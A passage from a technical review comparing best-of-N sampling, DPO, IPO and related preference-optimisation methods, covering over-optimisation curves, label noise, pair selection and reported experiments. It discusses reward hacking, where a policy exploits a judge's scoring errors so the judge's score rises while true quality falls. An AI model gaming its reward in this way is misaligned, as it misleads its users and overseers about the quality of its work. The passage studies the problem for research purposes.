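An isolated mistake of that kind hardly matters to best-of-N. The danger is a fault that many responses share, such as padding that the judge mistakes for thoroughness, and E can stand for all of them. If E's score is anywhere above 3, a larger N eventually makes things worse:

| N | Chance of returning E | Win rate by the judge's ranking | Win rate by the true ranking | Average true reward |
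|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% | 1.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 78% | 76% | 2.51 |
| 8 | 8% | 85% | 79% | 2.67 |
| 16 | 15% | 88% | 76% | 2.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 93% | 52% | 1.58 |
| 256 | 92% | 99% | 19% | 0.23 |

Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-N can reach its usual win rate of N/(N + 1), as measured by the judge, while falling further and further behind in true reward.

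DPO learns the same error if this judge labels its pairs. With noiseless labels, DPO's limit is a policy that always answers E. If the preferred responses are best-of-2 winners and the rejected ones are independent reference samples, DPO's target at β = 0.1 is roughly best-of-11. E's share is 2% among the winners and 14% in the target.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) is the standard early reference for these curves. Later researchers have measured them on tasks with checkable answers, where true quality is whether the answer is right.

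In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% when they used a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, but raised it by 13.1% when they used one of 7 billion.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* tested three more recent reference models on the same task, with 512 stored responses per problem and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. The selected response's score kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer therefore can't choose N from the scores alone and needs at least some true outcomes. The paper proposes a cautious rule for using these outcomes. It keeps N = 1 unless the data support an improvement with high confidence.

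The decline has a statistical explanation. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, using six reward models. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. The higher average favours correct responses when there are few draws, but with many draws the selection depends on the extreme scores, and the wider spread can give an incorrect response the highest score.

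If both sets of scores are normal, the highest of N scores lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above its average. Setting the highest correct and highest incorrect scores equal gives a turning point of about

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / ( 2 · (difference in standard deviations)² ) )

Suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for incorrect ones. The turning point is then about 7 draws. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.25 instead, the turning point is about 3,000 draws. Small differences between judges can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the decline. These figures are approximate, because the formula gives the N at which the highest correct and highest incorrect scores are about equal, which is not exactly the best N, and because real scores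 are only roughly normal.

Yano and colleagues also estimated the turning point without knowing which answers were correct, by fitting two overlapping normal curves to the scores and treating the higher-scoring curve as the correct responses. Stopping at the estimated point saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where over-optimisation occurred. The method assumes that the judge gives correct answers higher scores on average, so it would not help if the judge favoured wrong ones.

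The possible gain from best-of-N also grows slowly with N. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the same √(2 log N) as an upper limit on what any selection rule can achieve when true rewards are normally distributed. Going from 16 draws to 256 raises that limit only from 2.4 to 3.3 standard deviations. They recommend pessimistic selection, which marks down responses whose scores are uncertain.

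### Responses that the pairs do not cover

In a dataset with one pair per prompt, E would appear in only about 2% of the pairs. If it appears in none of them, the DPO loss doesn't determine its probability. The policy will still give E some implicit reward, based on how E resembles responses to other prompts. If longer responses usually won in those pairs, E may gain probability only because it is long.

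A single comparison involving E may not help. Suppose the labels come from a Bradley-Terry judge who correctly values E at 0. Against a random choice of A, B, C or D, E still wins about 23% of the time. If a win is E's only label, no other label in the data lowers E's reward, and a sufficiently flexible policy can keep increasing E's implicit reward. The fitted reward is then badly wrong even though the judge made no systematic mistake.

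Like DPO, reward models extrapolate beyond the labelled pairs, so two-stage RLHF and best-of-N also have this problem. Best-of-N limits the damage because it only returns responses sampled from the reference model, which the reward model can score more reliably if it was trained on similar responses. A DPO policy can shift probability to text that the reference model would almost never generate, where neither the pairs nor the reference model does much to prevent errors.

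### Noisy labels

Random errors in the labels keep DPO's reward gaps finite, but the policy can still change a great deal. If D would always beat C but the labeller picks C by mistake 10% of the time, the gap between them settles at log 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the ratio of D's probability to C's by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

Careless labelling errors also shrink the apparent reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers prefer the worse response less often as the gap widens, but a labeller who clicks the wrong button does so equally often for all pairs. If such errors reverse 10% of the labels, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.78, a true gap of 3 appears as 1.83, and no gap can appear larger than 2.2. DPO therefore shifts the model less towards the better response, and the shortfall is greatest where the true gap is largest.

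The effect on IPO is simpler. Reversing a share q of the labels multiplies every difference in winning probability by 1 − 2q, which has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2q. With 10% of the labels reversed, IPO at β = 0.1 has the same target as it would at β = 0.125 with no labels reversed.

The effect of noise on best-of-N depends on where it enters. If a noisy judge picks each winner directly, it sometimes picks a worse response, as soft best-of-N does. If the noisy labels train a reward model that picks the winners, much of the noise averages out. The 10% of slips don't change which of two responses is preferred more often, so with enough data the reward model would still rank them correctly. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that labellers share. If most labellers prefer confident answers to correct ones, more labels only reinforce the reward model's wrong ranking.

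### Two verdicts on best-of-N

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N makes suboptimal use of an imperfect judge, even with the best choice of N. Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Adam Block is an author of both papers, which measure different things:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High expected true reward | High win rate by the true ranking |
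| Judge's error | Average squared error of the score | How often the judge misorders two reference samples |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with too large an N | True reward falls | Win rate falls |

Both compare best-of-N with some good policy π\* that the reference model covers reasonably well. For Huang and colleagues, coverage is a number C, the average of π\*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π\*. Write ε² for the judge's average squared error on the reference model's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N's expected reward falls short of π\*'s by at most

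C/N + √(N·ε²)

The C/N term covers the risk of not drawing a good enough response. The other term arises because best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely. The average squared error among winners is therefore at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √N·ε.

Choosing N to balance the two terms gives best-of-N a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that it cannot do better in general. The best possible method has a loss proportional to ε. Making the judge's typical error 1,000 times smaller would therefore reduce best-of-N's loss by a factor of 100 and the best method's by a factor of 1,000.

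Huang and colleagues' own method reaches the better rate by weighting each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. This weighting is optimal when a chi-squared penalty replaces the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty punishes large increases in probability more heavily. Because the weight grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially, the method at β = 1 returns E 9% of the time when the judge gives E a score of 10, compared with 97% for the exponential tilt. They note that the exponential tilt can also miss the better rate, whatever β is, so their result does not favour DPO's target over best-of-N.

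Sriraman and Block object to squared error because it depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-N ignores. In the example with E, raising E's score from 3.1 to 10 increases the average squared error from about 0.1 to 1, but the share of misordered pairs stays at 1.7%, counting a misjudged tie as half, and best-of-N behaves the same. Using this share as the measure of error, they bound best-of-N's loss in win rate by roughly N times the judge's error, plus a term for what N draws are likely to miss. They also prove that no other way of selecting from the samples can do substantially better in general. By the same measure, the chi-squared method can be worse than their own alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

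Nearly all of the disagreement comes from whether performance is measured by expected reward or by win rate. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare responses with very high reward. Misjudging them lowers expected reward a lot but win rate very little, because a superb response still counts as only one win. When every response is simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal. Huang and colleagues' main experiments all use such tasks, so they do not test the case where the two theories differ.

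Each theory also needs its own measure of error. Sriraman and Block prove that a judge that misorders almost no pairs can still cause an unlimited loss of expected reward. This is partly because multiplying all true rewards by a thousand multiplies the loss without changing the ranking. Conversely, if all responses are nearly equal in value, a judge can rank them at random and still have a tiny squared error. Sriraman and Block suggest that best-of-N's suboptimality is an artefact of the earlier assumptions. That is fair if only comparisons exist, but it goes too far if the rewards measure something real, such as money lost.

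Neither paper argues for a large N. Sriraman and Block's alternative draws many responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M, where M is fixed in advance. In the example, with M = 8, it returns E about 8% of the time however many responses it draws, and the average true reward stays at about 2.76, slightly above the highest average that best-of-N reaches.

### When the size of a reward matters

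Choosing the best of several drawn responses requires only the order of their rewards, but deciding how far to move from the reference model also requires the size of the differences. Suppose the four original responses, A to D, have rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Best-of-4 returns D 68% of the time, although D is hardly better than A. The exponential tilt at β = 0.1 returns it 29% of the time. On such a prompt, best-of-N gives up much of the reference model's variety for almost no benefit, and if the judge's errors are larger than 0.03, best-of-N is mostly selecting on those errors.

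The size of a reward gap is informative if someone measured the rewards directly, as with the share of tests that a program passes, or if the data contain enough comparisons between close responses to estimate how often each one wins. Large gaps are much harder to estimate. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 5 means that the weaker response wins about once in 150 comparisons, and a gap of 10 means about once in 22,000. Few datasets contain enough comparisons to distinguish these rates, so the fitted size depends mainly on regularisation, the length of training and how the model extrapolates. Yet at β = 1, increasing the gap from 5 to 10 makes the exponential tilt multiply the stronger response's weight relative to the weaker one by a further factor of about 148.

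IPO's use of winning probabilities is a reasonable compromise when the labels are noisy. These probabilities are sensitive to the size of small reward gaps, which the data can determine, but barely depend on the size of large ones. For example, widening a gap from 5 to 10 raises the chance of winning that comparison by less than one percentage point.

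## Data, cost and measured comparisons

DPO can train on a fixed set of human comparisons without generating new text. Best-of-N distillation needs new responses from the reference model and a judgement of each one, so it costs more. This difference also complicates experiments that compare the two, because the methods often learn from different data.

### Counting responses and judgements

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and wants to train with N = 8. The first pass over the prompts then requires:

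| Method | New responses | New judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing human pairs | 0 | 0 |
| DPO on two fresh responses per prompt | 20,000 | 10,000 comparisons |
| DPO or BoNBoN on best-and-worst-of-8 pairs | 80,000 | 80,000 scores |
| BOND, with 16 samples per quantile | 250,000 | 250,000 scores |
| Variational best-of-N, with 32 samples per quantile | 330,000 | 330,000 scores |

The last two rows include one response per prompt from the policy itself. If the reference model stays fixed and the developer stores its responses, each later pass needs only 10,000 new ones. Amini and colleagues found that, with those responses stored, variational best-of-N takes no longer to train than PPO. At N = 100, it would still need the same number of responses, whereas BoNBoN would need a million.

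The first row appears to have no data cost because someone has already paid for the comparisons. The reward model in the lower rows was usually trained on human comparisons too. A developer who owns a set of human comparisons can train a model on it directly with DPO, or train a judge on it and apply the judge to new responses.

Human judgements cost more than scores from a reward model. Finding both the best and the worst of eight responses takes ten comparisons: four to split them into winners and losers, three to find the best winner and three to find the worst loser. For 10,000 prompts, that makes 100,000 comparisons, ten times as many as judging one pair per prompt.

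Distillation saves seven generations on every answer that would otherwise use best-of-8 sampling. Not counting the compute used for training, these savings offset the 80,000 responses generated for BoNBoN's training data after about 11,400 answers, which a public chatbot would produce very quickly.

### BoNBoN and DPO on the same pairs

Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO on single-turn dialogue and on summarising Reddit posts. The dialogue data were 106,754 examples from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The reference model was Pythia-2.8B, an open model released in 2023, after supervised training on the preferred responses in each dataset.

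A publicly available reward model served as the ground truth. It relabelled the original human pairs, ranked the new samples and determined the final win rates, so every method was trained and tested using that model's preferences. This removes disagreement between judges from the comparison, but it also means the results contain no evidence about what people would prefer.

Gui and colleagues trained models with both DPO and IPO on the original pairs and, separately, on best-and-worst-of-8 pairs, using several values of β. BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and change from the reference model, whether they measured change by estimated KL divergence or by average response length. Some DPO and IPO models with win rates of around 85%, close to the 88.9% of ideal best-of-8, wrote responses nearly twice as long as the reference model's. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this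 increase in length well.

Best-of-8 sampling itself barely changed answer length. The reward model therefore cannot have scored long answers much higher than short ones, and the extra length probably came from likelihood displacement.

The values of β that Gui and colleagues tried for IPO include the one BoNBoN uses at N = 8. With that β and best-and-worst-of-8 pairs, the two methods differ only in BoNBoN's supervised term. BoNBoN did far better even though that term has a tiny weight, which supports the earlier explanation that the term matters because the pairs leave much of the policy undetermined. Making β five times larger or smaller in BoNBoN's IPO term gave either a clearly lower win rate or much longer responses. This supports the choice of target gap in practice, although the best-of-8 policy does not minimise the squared loss.

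Comparing DPO on the two kinds of pairs tests the effect of the data, since the loss stays the same. Training on the model's own best and worst samples worked substantially better than training on the original pairs, even though Pythia-2.8B is a weak model. This comparison is less well controlled, because each new pair draws on eight scored responses and each original pair on only two.

A model with a high win rate against a weak reference model can also still give bad answers. When both were asked whether the world is flat or round, the reference model's answer defended the flat-earth view. The BoNBoN model's answer began by calling the world largely flat, then added that scientists no longer accept this.

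### Variational best-of-N on reviews and summaries

Amini and colleagues ran a broader comparison on a smaller model. They used GPT-2 to continue film reviews from prompts of two to eight tokens. They trained on 5,000 prompts and tested on 512. The reward was the probability, according to a sentiment classifier, that the review was positive.

They trained many models with each method, varying N or β, and found which ones lay on the frontier. A model is on the win-rate frontier if no other model has both a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence, and the reward frontier uses average reward instead. Each method's share of the models on the two frontiers was:

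| Method | Win-rate frontier | Reward frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO nearly matched variational best-of-N on win rate but fell well behind on average reward, where PPO overtook it. Amini and colleagues suggest that DPO's use of contrasting pairs may explain this. A more specific reason is that DPO's labels record only which review scored higher, so a pair scored 0.98 and 0.97 counts as much as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2, although the second difference affects the average far more. PPO trains on the scores themselves. But variational best-of-N also ignores the size of the scores, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

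These shares should be read cautiously because they depend on how many settings the researchers tried for each method and where those settings fell. They also don't distinguish models that narrowly miss the frontier from those that miss it by a wide margin.

In the summarisation test, which used Pythia-2.8B, DPO and BoNBoN were competitive at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but at 0.75 and 1 their average scores dropped sharply, to near or below the reference model's. The formulas for each method's target describe sampling at temperature 1, so the results at that temperature are more relevant for judging how closely a method reaches its target. Sampling at a low temperature can hide that training has made poor responses more likely.

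Amini and colleagues trained only on posts about relationships but also tested on other topics. The change of topic made little difference to most of the trained models.

### Why BoNBoN comes first in one study and last in another

Part of the disagreement may come from a mistake. As noted earlier, Amini and colleagues invert BoNBoN's target gap when they describe the method. If their code followed that formula, their BoNBoN models were trained towards almost no change at larger N, and we could learn nothing about the method from the poor result. We can't tell from their paper whether the code has the same error.

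The methods also learned from different amounts of data. DPO used six reviews per prompt, arranged into 12 comparisons, while BoNBoN used two reviews. Amini and colleagues mention that this gives DPO a slight advantage and that their own method, variational best-of-N, still did better. But variational best-of-N had about 200 additional reference samples per prompt for estimating quantiles, or a million responses over the training set, compared with 30,000 for DPO. The policy did not imitate those samples, but they provided much more detailed information about how each response ranked.

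The experiment by Gui and colleagues on best-and-worst-of-8 pairs is therefore the stronger evidence about which loss is better, because every method uses the same pairs. It supports adding a supervised term to a pairwise loss. It does not include BOND or variational best-of-N, which might have beaten BoNBoN with the same reward model.

In their language-model experiment with WIND, Yang and colleagues held more of the data constant by giving WIND, SPPO and the J-BOND variant the same prompts, preference model and starting point.

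WIND's small lead in that experiment could be due to chance. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, a score of 76% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. After three rounds, WIND was 2.3 points ahead of SPPO and 1.1 ahead of the J-BOND variant. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all nine models from the three rounds scored between 65.6% and 65.9%. Yang and colleagues did not include DPO. None of the tests measures how far a model is from a best-of-N distribution, so the results don't show how well each method distils.

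### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

Gui and colleagues suggest that the reported advantage of methods that generate text during training may be artificial, because DPO usually trains on old pairs from other models and would do better on fresh ones. They did not run any methods that generate text during training. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the question more directly in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* by giving ordinary and iterative DPO the same initial comparisons.

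The paper's iterative DPO first fits a preference model to those comparisons. The policy then generates several responses to each prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on the pairs, with three rounds in total. In place of true preferences, the paper used a large reward model to label the initial pairs, with Bradley-Terry noise, and to evaluate the final models. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so the paper's most careful comparison uses old, small models even though the paper is recent.

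The preference model was trained only on the initial comparisons, so it cannot add information to them, yet iterative DPO did better. Researchers usually credit the fresh samples, which let a policy learn from its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues agree that these help but argue that the separate preference model also matters, because it learns more from the same comparisons than DPO's implicit reward does. In their tests, the preference model was more accurate than the implicit reward at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

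They also found that its predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones. This finding may be unreliable because their formula for DPO's probabilities in this test leaves out β. With β = 0.1, a correctly learned reward gap of 1 should give a probability of 0.73, but the formula without β would give more than 0.9999. If the measurement used that formula, DPO would look overconfident even after learning perfectly. The accuracy test is unaffected because β doesn't change the order of the responses.

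Another of their experiments helps explain the difference. When they flipped labels at random, DPO's policy could memorise the flipped labels, but a preference model built on the same network could not. The preference model reduces each response to a single score through one small layer, so it is less able to fit noise.

Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, improves DPO without new samples by training the policy to match a mixture of the original label and the preference model's estimate. If the preferred response has an estimated 70% chance of winning and the label and estimate have equal weight, the target probability is 0.85. The implicit reward gap then settles at 1.73.

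The results for Pythia-2.8B include the method of Fisch and colleagues, who fit the policy to a reward model's scores. The last two columns give the win rate against the starting model after the researchers flipped some of the labels:

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the dataset's preferred responses | Training time | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped |
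|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours | 66.0% | 52.1% |
| Fisch and colleagues | 79.5% | 49.7% | 1.54 hours | 68.4% | 52.4% |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours | 71.4% | 54.2% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours | 67.2% | 16.8% |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO. That is fair when both are compared with the starting model, but iterative DPO is eight points ahead when they are compared with the dataset's preferred responses. DP3O also closes only about a third of the gap in average true reward between ordinary and iterative DPO. Better use of the fixed labels therefore accounts for some of iterative DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO, and fresh samples probably account for much of the rest.

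With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO became much worse than the model it started from. Its win rate fell from 24% after the first round to 17% after the third. A preference model that had learned nothing would choose pairs at random and leave the win rate near 50%, so this one must have consistently favoured worse responses. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses from each set of samples then turned its weak and mistaken preferences into seemingly certain labels. Ordinary DPO learned almost nothing from the same data, so it was harmed far less.

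Zhang and colleagues also tested DP3O on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B using AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a stronger model. After a correction for length, DP3O won 17.6% of comparisons on Mistral-7B and 19.3% on Llama-3-8B, against 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO. All the methods compared used fixed pairs, so the results don't show whether fresh samples help.

### Which two responses to train on

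A developer can choose a pair from N scored responses in many ways, including those used in three papers from 2024. *West-of-N* pairs the best response with the worst, but uses the pairs to train a reward model rather than the policy. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* applies the same rule to DPO, with four responses per prompt, and has the model judge its own responses. *RS-DPO* keeps every pair whose difference in score exceeds a threshold, so a single prompt can contribute several pairs.

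The usual rule is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. *Finding the Sweet Spot*, a 2025 paper, tested this rule with many more responses and found that results got worse as the number of samples grew. The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven positions in the score distribution, on four models, and found that the rejected response worked best at about two standard deviations below the mean.

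This finding does not necessarily count against the usual rule at N = 8. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 8 responses is on average only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and it takes about 27 responses for the worst to average 2 standard deviations below. The finding suggests caution at larger N, where the worst response may be broken text that teaches the policy little about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one.

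A developer can also change how the best response is chosen. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains models for two goals at once, such as practical help and warmth in emotional support. If one response scores 0.9 for help and 0.3 for warmth, and another scores 0.55 and 0.6, the first has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.15. *MINT* ranks responses by their lower score, so it places the second first. It then trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked of 8 responses with an ordinary DPO loss at β = 0.1.

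On 406 test turns from 30 emotional-support conversations, the average weaker score rose from 0.37 for a model trained to imitate human supporters to 0.64 for MINT. In price negotiation, with Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The emotional-support gain persisted over ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, but the negotiation gain was significant only on the first turn and vanished by the eighth. In emotional support, MINT also had no lasting advantage over the model before imitation training, which averaged 0.315 over full conversations, compared with 0.292 for MINT.

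Tu and colleagues conclude that their rule helps most when the starting model neglects one of the goals. But they did not train a model on pairs chosen by the sum of the scores, so ordinary best-and-worst selection might have produced much of the improvement. The language model that chose the training pairs also graded the results, so the claim that MINT surpassed human supporters is rather weak.

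MINT's pairs also differ from those in the theory, because they are not the best and worst of eight independent draws from the reference model. To get more varied responses, Tu and colleagues prompted the model to take different stances, such as focusing on the task or on rapport. They also discarded pairs whose scores were too close. Changes like these are common, and each one makes DPO's target differ from the one given by the formulas for best-of-N data.

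### Released models

The experiments above mostly use small models, but developers have also applied both approaches to models that people use. Google kept using best-of-N distillation after Gemma 1.1. Its March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 lists an improved version of BOND and two methods for averaging models among the methods used in the reinforcement learning stage. The report does not give BOND's contribution separately.

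Meta combined the two approaches in Llama 3, according to its 2024 report. In each round, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest and used it for supervised training. It then ran DPO on human comparisons, mostly of responses from recent versions of the model. The DPO loss included a supervised term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, for much the same reason as BoNBoN's. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 describes a light DPO stage after reinforcement learning, but not how Meta chose the pairs.

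Alibaba's December 2024 report on Qwen2.5 describes DPO on about 150,000 pairs. After supervised training, the developers sampled responses from their own model, then used those that passed checks as preferred responses and those that failed as rejected ones. The checks were pass-or-fail, so the responses were not ranked from best to worst.

The Allen Institute for AI avoided ranking responses for Olmo 3 Think, released in November 2025. It took the preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two models write their responses independently, so the earlier result for independent pairs applies, and the policy learns whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including style.
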